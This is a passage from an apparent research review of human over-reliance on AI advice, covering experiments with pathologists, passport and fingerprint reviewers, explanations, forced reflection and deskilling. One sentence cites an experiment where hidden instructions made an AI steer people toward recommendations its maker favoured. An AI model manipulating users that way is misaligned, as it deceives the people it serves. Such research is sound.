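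Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that pathologists with more years of practice gave the AI's predictions less weight. The difference between the most and least experienced groups was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only two of the 28 pathologists had less than five years of experience.

Experts may also use AI differently when they can choose how much to delegate. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, so an employer who counted completed tasks would have overrated them. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less.

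In the Anthropic experiment, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. One possible reason is that expertise helps people spot errors, and the agent's options contained none. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again and see that a wrong suggestion doesn't fit, but an analyst who checks a defensible method will find no error to correct. With only 50 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of experience.

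Time pressure has inconsistent effects. The pathologists gave the AI's predictions more weight when they had ten seconds (0.54, compared with 0.48 without a limit), but the number of right answers that turned wrong was the same in both conditions, 19 out of 280. The errors in those cases averaged 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Shaw and Nave also put some people under time pressure, which lowered their scores in general, but people followed the chatbot's right and wrong answers with or without it.

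A countdown also differs from the pressure of a real workplace. A pathologist with a full tray of samples can decide to spend five minutes on a difficult one and hurry through the rest. If the hospital gives her more samples, she has less time to check each one and may respond by trusting the AI on whole categories of cases. None of these experiments tested whether a heavier workload has this effect.

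Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their aided estimates had relied on it more. Perhaps confident people stop checking, but it seems at least as likely that agreeing with the AI made them more certain. Their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 with the AI. In the Anthropic experiment, analysts who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else, so a supervisor can't find over-reliance by looking for people who seem unsure.

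### Whether wrong advice costs more than right advice gains

The net effect of advice depends on how people respond to it and how often it is right. Suppose a clerk decides 1,000 claims and would get 800 right by herself. When the software disagrees with her, she changes her decision half the time.

| | Good software | Poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Claims where she is wrong and the software is right | 150 | 100 |
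| Claims where she is right and the software is wrong | 50 | 400 |
| Errors she corrects | 75 | 50 |
| Errors she adds | 25 | 200 |

With the good software she gets 50 more decisions right, and with the poor software she gets 150 fewer, although she behaves the same way in both cases. An experimenter who chooses how often the AI is wrong therefore partly determines whether its advice helps or harms. The advice in the aircraft experiment was no better than chance, and nobody would buy such a system, so the size of the losses there is not a guide to the losses a military would suffer with a good system.

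Shaw and Nave's figures suggest that a right answer from the chatbot raises people's accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowers it by 15. At those rates, the chatbot helps on average if it is right more than about 38 per cent of the time. Most current chatbots would easily exceed that on ordinary questions. This calculation assumes that people respond to the chatbot in the same way however accurate it is, and that all errors are equally bad.

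The Anthropic experiment also suggests a large gain. According to 凤凰网, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Most clients would accept an agent's influence over some defensible choices in return for far fewer mistakes. They might feel differently if the agent's maker had an interest in the recommendation, as the hidden instructions in Sabour and Liu's experiment show.

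So in most settings where the AI is clearly better than the person, the gain from right advice probably exceeds the harm from over-reliance. The pathology results are a reason not to assume this for every use. The AI lowered the average error, but at the threshold that decides whether to run a DNA test, the experts who followed it lost slightly more right answers than they gained. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that threshold, the laboratory may run a test that misses a genetic change, and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Rosbach and colleagues consider the opposite mistake generally less harmful.

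Under-reliance also harms people, but the harm is harder to detect. A patient whose doctor overrules a correct warning may never learn that there was one, and studies of errors caused by computers will miss such cases. Beck and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it was more accurate than humans overall. An employer who responds to over-reliance by telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore replace one set of errors with another.

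Most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and an hour or two, so they missed much of what happens at work. They provide little evidence about omission errors. Kahn and colleagues, for example, could not measure them, because people who got no advice had no chance to change their answers. The participants rarely learned whether they had been right, so they could not work out when to trust the AI. The researchers also could not see whether people lose the skill to form a first opinion after years of advice. As in the flight simulators, the AI made mistakes far more often than an employer would tolerate, so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a clerk who sees one false flag a month.

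## Experiments with people who review the software's hits

A low acceptance threshold would do little harm if reviewers removed nearly all of the software's false hits. Psychologists have tested how well people do this with faces and fingerprints.

### Why reviewers see lookalikes

Most people can tell a suspect's photograph from a random stranger's. A reviewer has a harder task because the software has already searched the database for the people who look most like the suspect. Suppose that one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like him to fool a careful reviewer. Eight people picked at random would almost never include such a lookalike, but a database of a million photographs would contain about ten, and good software would put them at the top of its list. If the suspect is not in the database, the reviewer may see only lookalikes.

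Fingerprint examiners have the same problem with "close non-matches", very similar prints from different people. Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu studied a compulsory proficiency test for 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies that included two such pairs. According to Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), the false positive rate was 15.9 per cent (17 of 107) on one pair and 28.1 per cent (27 of 96) on the other. A search of a very large database will find pairs like these, but the results are not error rates for ordinary casework, since the test used only two pairs and both were unusually hard.

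### Choosing from a list of faces

When someone applies for a passport, officials may check whether the same person already holds one under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) copied this task from the Australian Passport Office. Software from Cognitec, which also supplies the British police, searched more than a million passport photographs and listed the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

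In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45 per cent of lists when the applicant was an adult and 39 per cent when the applicant was a child. The second experiment compared three groups, who had 18 seconds for each list:

| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
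| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50 per cent but caught no fraud. The staff's work therefore had some value, but they made many mistakes.

The passport staff had been in the job for eight years on average and checked about 60 lists a day at work. Yet they did no better than students, and those with longer service did no better than newcomers. One likely reason is that an officer who approves an impostor rarely finds out. The specialists picked the wrong face less often than the other groups, but they missed the applicant just as often when the applicant's face was on the list. With only seven of them in the study, White and colleagues could not tell whether training or natural ability explained the specialists' advantage.

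The test was harder than some real work because it had a time limit and the adults' photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But real work is harder in another way, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, according to one estimate that White and colleagues cite.

### Fingerprint examiners who did not know about the test

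*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes an experiment hidden in the everyday casework of 23 qualified examiners. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, each with a computer-generated list of 10 or 20 possible matches, and had to judge every print on every list. The researchers had put the true match in about half of the lists, at or near the top or bottom.

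The examiners missed 27.4 per cent of the true matches. They also made 49 false identifications in 55,200 comparisons, or 12 if we leave out lists where an examiner reported more than one match and had probably clicked the wrong button. The false identification rate was below 0.1 per cent per comparison, but each mark required an average of 15 comparisons, so the rate per list was at most about 1 in 75, or 1 in 300 without the likely slips.

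That is still far lower than the rates on Koehler and Liu's pairs. Dror and Wertheim warn that their database held prints from only about 3,000 people, so it probably contained few lookalikes.

The false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list, even when the true match was further down. Examiners may have expected to find a match at the top, or they may have made more mistakes there because the software ranked the most similar prints first. Dror and Wertheim reject the second explanation because some errors occurred in lists that contained the true match. This is not a strong argument, since an examiner could overlook the true match and still mistake a similar print above it for a match. Their next experiment, in which they shuffled some of the lists, is better evidence. The 31 false identifications again clustered near the top, although Dror and Wertheim did not report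 results for the shuffled lists separately.

### What happens when the software declares a match

A reviewer often sees the software's verdict along with the faces. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested how seeing a verdict affects people's judgments. They tested 376 volunteers and analysed the results of 343. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper with no time limit. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, that read "same person" or "different people". Each label was wrong half the time.

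| Label | Pairs of different people judged "same" | Pairs of the same person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The difference between the two labels was statistically significant for both kinds of pair. Howard and colleagues did not separately test the difference between 25 and 19 per cent.

A label could cause errors by distracting people from the faces, or people might look just as carefully but need less convincing to agree with the label. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found that people were usually less accurate with a misleading label than with no verdict, and suspected distraction. Howard and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell matching faces from non-matching ones (their sensitivity)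 and how much resemblance they require before answering "same" (their criterion). The labels shifted the criterion but had no clear effect on sensitivity. Measured sensitivity was slightly lower with a "same person" label than with none (1.24 against 1.39), so a small amount of distraction remains possible.

As in the experiment with army cadets, it made almost no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. The verdict's influence also depends on how difficult the comparison is. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people followed the software more when the faces were masked.

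In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs of faces before and after seeing a simulated system's verdict. Participants knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Seeing its verdicts raised their accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but they would have done much better by accepting every verdict.

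Hua and colleagues had the system give the wrong verdict on six pairs of faces, chosen because real software had scored them close to the borderline. The wrong verdicts lowered people's accuracy on those pairs by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. By a rough calculation from the published counts, people whom the system contradicted switched to its verdict about 49 per cent of the time when it was correct and about 39 per cent when it was wrong, so they were not much good at telling which verdicts to follow.

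A police reviewer may also see a similarity score or a suspect's criminal record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 American adults two simulated searches, each with a picture of a criminal and three candidates. All the candidates were presumably innocent. People could answer "none of them", but 74 per cent picked a candidate in one search and 57 per cent in the other.

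In the first search, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score from the software of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the face with the highest score as most like the criminal, but they picked all three as the criminal about equally often. In the second search, each candidate had a randomly assigned piece of background information. The one with past convictions for similar crimes received 51 per cent of the picks, compared with 26 and 23 per cent for the others. The two searches used faces of different races, which might partly explain why the criminal record changed whom people picked and the confidence score didn't.

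All but 21 of the participants failed an attention check. Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention weakens the measured effects of scores and records. But careless participants may also have clicked a face at random, which would make the 74 per cent figure too high.

### When most alerts are false

Reviewers can also become too sceptical. If most alerts are false, people may start to ignore them all, including the true ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. One operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, learned to ignore its error messages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she failed to notice when the machine's settings would overdose a patient.

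Von Felten and colleagues found a similar effect in their experiment on diagnosing colds, influenza and dengue fever. Each participant used two AI tools. The researchers had trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, so the second diagnosed dengue far too often. They chose the test cases so that each tool was wrong half the time. When participants were wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer 55 per cent of the time with the balanced tool but only 12 per cent with the dengue tool. They also resisted the dengue tool's wrong advice more often, 75 per cent of the time compared with 58 per cent for the balanced tool.

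Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, but the researchers drew the cases from data with equal numbers of each disease. Anyone who believed the instructions had a good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, even a correct one, so the experiment did not test only whether false alarms lead people to ignore correct ones.

The dengue tool influenced people even though they rejected most of its corrections. Its advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced tool's advice. As they went through more cases with it, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing any advice. They seem to have come to believe that dengue was as common as the tool's overstated results suggested.

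Von Felten and colleagues connect this drift with base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. One of their examples is a breast cancer test that detects 80 per cent of cancers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of healthy women. If 100 women in 10,000 have cancer, it correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 990 others. Fewer than 8 per cent of the women it flags have cancer, but people, including doctors, often put the figure at 80 per cent. An officer could misread the Home Office's figure of "over 99 per cent" for the police software in the same way.

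The participants partly took base rates into account. Before receiving any advice, they chose dengue less often than a cold, as the instructions implied they should, but they chose influenza about as often as a cold. An officer who reviews hits may have no such instructions. She could work out how many hits are wrong if she learned how each case ended. The dengue results suggest that if she sees only the hits, she may come to think true matches are more common than they are.

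### One hundred false hits

Suppose a manager wants to know how many of 100 false hits will get past reviewers who perform like Howard and colleagues' volunteers. He tests the reviewers on unlabelled pairs of faces, finds that they wrongly accept 19 per cent, and expects 19 of the false hits to get through. But in their real work, the software has already declared each pair a match. With that label, the volunteers wrongly accepted 25 per cent, so 25 false hits get through, about a third more than he expected.

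The reviewers still remove 75 false hits, but they also reject correct ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 police searches, a threshold of 0.70 gave about 100 correct hits and 293 false ones. These reviewers would accept about 72 of the correct hits and 73 of the false ones, so about half of the hits they accepted would be wrong. A threshold of 0.85 with no review gave 97 correct hits and 2 false ones. Specialist examiners would probably do better than the volunteers, and the higher threshold could miss more suspects if the photographs were poor. Even so, the example suggests that human review is a weak substitute for a strict threshold.

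Multiplying the software's error rate by the reviewer's gives the rate of errors that get past both only if the reviewer's rate was measured on the software's own false hits, under normal working conditions. A test without the software's labels leaves out its influence on the reviewer, and a test with random strangers leaves out the lookalikes. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people's first answers, given before they saw the system's verdict, were right about 45 per cent of the time on the six pairs where the system would be wrong and about 67 per cent of the time on the rest. Those six pairs were therefore harder for people even without the system's influence.

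Adding a second reviewer creates the same difficulty. If two reviewers each accept 25 per cent of false hits and their errors are unrelated, about 6 in 100 will get past both. But the 25 that the first reviewer accepts probably include the closest lookalikes, which the second is also most likely to accept. The second reviewer may also know what the first decided. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people's answers moved towards the verdict of a fictional "super-recognizer", someone with an exceptional memory for faces, and being good at recognising faces did not protect them. The number that gets past both reviewers is therefore probably between 6 and 25, and a police force could find it only by testing the two together.

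## Tests of explanations, independent evidence and forced reflection

Reviewers usually see a computer's verdict without the reasoning behind it. If this causes over-reliance, people should catch more of the computer's mistakes once they can see its reasons. Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of whether explanations and other design changes helped people to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Seven studies found an improvement, five found that reliance got worse, and six found no explicit effect.

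### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and to answer questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law questions right, roughly as well as people did alone. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for a review or a short argument for a law question.

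On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. They made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, most clearly on the beer reviews and the law questions. The explanations seem to have persuaded people without helping them to tell good advice from bad. Bansal and colleagues point out that listeners often agree with explanations from other people too, even when those explanations are wrong.

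The researchers also tried adding an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the AI less often on those answers, but their final accuracy did not improve, possibly because they still had to spot the AI's high-confidence mistakes. Only one of the 25 high-confidence answers in each set of reviews was wrong, so little prompted people to look for it.

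### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, so an explanation should help only if it makes checking much easier than working alone.

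They tested this with mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit it named. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

- In small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance.
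- In the largest mazes, the path clearly reduced over-reliance. The result for medium mazes pointed the same way but was too uncertain to count as an effect.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because people had to match each word to a square.
- When the path changed colour after going through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.
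- People over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

The clerk in the benefits office faces a similar choice. In the earlier calculation, when only one flag in 200 was wrong, checking a file took £4 of her time and prevented an average of £2.50 of harm, so it was not worthwhile. If the software highlighted the employer's letter and cut the cost of checking to £1, she would have good reason to check every flag, even though the flags would be just as accurate as before.

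However, the maze results are weaker evidence about opacity than they seem. The highlighted path showed people where to look in the maze, which was independent evidence and was on the screen all along, but it did not reveal how the AI had chosen an exit. The researchers also made sure that every wrong explanation contained a visible error, but real explanations of wrong answers often don't. For example, the software might explain a wrong flag by stating, correctly, that the man's income has doubled. The clerk would find no error in that statement.

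### The parole experiment

Another kind of explanation warns users that a system may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 American adults without special expertise to grant or deny parole to offenders, using profiles adapted from court data. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation from a simulated AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias.

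Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of decisions without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in agreement of about seven percentage points to a rise of about two.

The AI was right exactly half the time, so someone who ignored it completely would still have agreed with it in about half of the cases. Combining the agreement figures with participants' accuracy gives a rough estimate of how they responded to good and bad advice:

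| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right recommendations | 68% | 66% |
| Followed wrong recommendations | 49% | 47% |

If the chart had any effect, it reduced the use of right and wrong advice about equally. This is unsurprising, because the researchers generated the charts at random and a chart could not show whether a particular recommendation was wrong. Even an accurate chart would only have been an undercutting defeater, giving a reason to doubt the advice but no evidence about the parole applicant.

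Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. But chance produces larger gaps when people make fewer decisions. Participants with no racial bias who were right 60 per cent of the time would have average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 decisions. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions did not matter, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement. With the chart, users' ratings of the system's usability fell from 73 to 65 out of 100.

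### Evidence that is one click away

The maze experiments suggest that people need evidence they can check easily more than they need an account of the system's reasoning. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied both evidence and explanations with 208 people who checked eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open the two documents it had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

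| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in acceptance were not statistically significant, but the explanations affected how much people read. Many seem to have treated an explanation as a substitute for the documents. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, but it could be more harmful when an explanation leaves out the one sentence that contradicts the verdict.

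People also accepted 63 per cent of the AI's verdicts when its certainty was high and 47 per cent when it was low, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases. A confidence display can therefore change people's decisions even when confidence is unrelated to accuracy, and it helps only if the system is more accurate when it is more confident.

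In an early trial of the experiment, the first three participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. To direct attention back to it, Warren and colleagues asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict, instead of whether the claim was true, and added a five-minute limit. Three people are too few to prove much, but their behaviour suggests that over-reliance depends partly on how an employer sets the task. A clerk whose job is to approve or reject the software's flags may pay more attention to the software than one whose job is to decide claims.

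Easy access to evidence matters too. Almost everyone in this experiment opened at least one document. Warren and colleagues discuss an earlier question-answering experiment in which the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

Even with the documents, participants accepted more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The AI had used the same documents, so a reader could find out whether it had misread them, but not whether they were false or left out something important.

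These experiments can't establish whether evidence helps more than explanations, because everyone in them could see the evidence, whether it was the review, the maze or the documents. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, because it examined both explanations and sources. Sources reduced people's reliance on a chatbot's wrong answers and increased their reliance on its right ones. Bansal and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. This favours evidence, although the tasks were too different to compare the sizes of the effects fairly. If few people open the links, some of the benefit may come from seeing a credible source's name rather than from reading the source.

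### Making people think before they accept

Evidence is of little use to someone who never looks at it. Forced reflection, which researchers call "cognitive forcing", interrupts the decision so that people cannot simply accept the computer's answer. Doctors and pilots already use methods like this, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In the benefits office, it could work in several ways:

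- **Deciding first:** the clerk reads the file and records a decision. The software then shows whether it has flagged the claim, and she can change her mind.
- **Delay:** she opens the file, but the flag appears only after 30 seconds.
- **Advice on request:** the flag stays hidden until she clicks to see it.
- **Partial explanation:** the software shows that the man's deposits have doubled and leaves her to work out why.
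- **Questions and counter-arguments:** before she can sign, the software asks whether a single payment could explain the increase, or shows her evidence that he is honest.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced the idea to research on AI advice and tested the first three methods. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a healthier one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, others were made to reflect by one of the three methods, and others had no AI.

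| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. The three methods did not differ significantly.

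Forced reflection also did not improve accuracy across all the meals. If people did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, they must have used its correct advice less. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient 67 per cent of the time with forced reflection and 72 per cent without it. At those rates, forced reflection would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about one time in five. If the AI was wrong one time in twenty, accuracy would fall by about four percentage points. The estimate is uncertain, and people might behave differently with a better AI. It also treats all errors as equally bad, although an error that harms an innocent claimant may be worse than others.

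Delays also take up staff time. A 30-second delay on each of 300 files would add up to two and a half hours of a clerk's day, and she might not spend it thinking about the files. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective methods in the meal experiment as often frustrating, complex or cumbersome. People did rate forced reflection as more complex than ordinary explanations, but on average they did not find the task significantly harder, or trust the AI or like the system significantly less. The more people trusted the AI and liked the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, so an office that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer may choose the wrong one.

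Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forced reflection mainly helps people who enjoy difficult thinking. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 per cent among these people and from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest. But both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three kinds of forced reflection failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, and they worked particularly badly for people who disliked effortful thinking. The paper also describes an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw complete solutions. This fits the maze results, because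 a partial solution leaves the user with more to work out before she can check the answer. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forced reflection made automation bias worse, and mentions the fatigue doctors develop when they see too many alerts.

### Reflection machines

A "reflection machine" is software that questions the user about a recommendation instead of giving one. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss one that Haselager and colleagues proposed for medicine. It might point out that a patient is unusual, ask why the diagnostic system reached its conclusion, or suggest that the doctor consider a less likely illness. Other researchers are exploring a similar tool for face recognition in public safety that would press users to explain the values behind their choices.

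Users may come to rely on the reflection machine too. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because the machine asks questions and does not state facts. Relying on a question would be less risky than following an order, but questions also direct users' attention.

If the tool prompts a doctor about a patient's age and smoking, the doctor may assume that nothing else in the file needs checking and miss a drug allergy. The tool would then have caused an omission error, the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

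Jovchevski and colleagues accept several other limits. A reflection machine is no use to someone who has only seconds to decide. Users may learn to type whatever gets them past the questions, as they do with many checklists. Over months, a conversational machine and its user could adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge the user. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest unpredictable follow-up questions as a remedy, but their case is philosophical and they report no trial of their own.

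They also favour building rebutting defeaters into the system, so that if it recommended one diagnosis, it would automatically display the laboratory results that point to another. Like the highlighted path in the maze, this saves the user the effort of searching for contrary evidence. It has the same weakness, since it works only if the system can find the evidence against its own answer. Too many such warnings would also overload users, who might ignore them all.

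### What a remedy changes about blame

A manager who installs one of these remedies can fairly blame the clerk for the false flags she still accepts only if the remedy made her better able to find the error. If the software shows her the employer's letter and she has time to read it, she has little excuse for ignoring it. If it adds only a sentence about doubled income, she is no better able to check the flag than she was before.

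She may nevertheless feel better informed. In the fact-checking experiment, some people saw the verdict explained and others saw it only restated. Those who saw the explanation rated it as more useful than the others rated the restatement (5.1 compared with 4.7 out of 7), but they were no better at rejecting wrong verdicts. Asking staff whether they understand a system therefore doesn't show an employer that they can check it. A better test is to plant some known errors and count how many they find.

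Deciding first also leaves a useful record. If the clerk approved the claim and then reversed her decision when the flag appeared, an investigator can see that the software probably changed her mind and ask what reason she had. But if the office punishes only reversals that turn out badly, she can protect herself by never changing her first answer, even when the flag is right.

A manager also should not judge a remedy by how often staff overrule the computer. Suppose that clerks accept all 1,000 of the computer's flags, 950 of which are correct, and that after training in scepticism they reject 100 at random. Agreement falls from 100 to 90 per cent, which looks like independent judgement. But on average they have rejected 95 correct flags and only 5 false ones, so 45 honest claimants still lose their payments.

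## Evidence that skill and judgement weaken with use

Volunteers' skills change little during an hour-long experiment, but someone who works with a computer for ten years may gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes, even if every decision along the way was reasonable.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can weaken operators' skills in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs need skills that the operator no longer practises.

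An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then corrects too far. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a novice. He may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. He takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

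Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. An operator who has to take over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant and has no time to form one. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Judging the computer's output is also difficult. A company may install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator then can't check each decision as it is made, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

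The first people to supervise automated plants had usually learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the plants depended on these people's skills, which later operators would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

### How one shortcut becomes dependence

The same thing could happen to the clerk in the benefits office. In the earlier calculation, reading a file took £4 of her time and wrongly stopping someone's payments did £500 of harm. If one flag in 100 is wrong, each unchecked flag does £5 of harm on average, so reading the file is barely worthwhile. But she skips it on busy days, and after two years she has read very few files.

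She now takes longer to understand income records, so a check costs £6. She also spots only half of the errors, so a check prevents £2.50 of harm on average. It now makes sense for her to leave the file closed, even though the software hasn't improved.

Each file a reviewer skips makes opening the next one slightly less useful, because she loses some of her skill at reading them. A file may still contain an employer's letter, but the letter is independent evidence only if she can see what it means. She comes to rely on the conclusions of a system that she could once have checked.

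### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with it.

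| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Even with the AI on, the doctors' detection rate was lower than the 28.4 per cent they had originally achieved without it. A randomised trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth, which would have lifted that rate to about 34 per cent. Something therefore seems to have reduced detection whether the AI was on or off. The doctors may have become worse, with the AI making up only part of the loss, since a fifth more than 22.4 per cent is about 27. But the later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas.

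The fall in detection may reflect a change in the patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients in the main comparison had come for a colonoscopy. At one centre, the detection rate fell by 12 percentage points from an unusually high 39.7 per cent, and unusually high rates tend to fall back by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season could have affected the results. The study had no similar centres without AI for comparison, so it could not show whether detection fell everywhere that winter.

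The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more dangerous, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so the study does not show that doctors missed more of them.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time in which to lose skill built up over that long. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. That would be closer to complacency than to the decay Bainbridge described.

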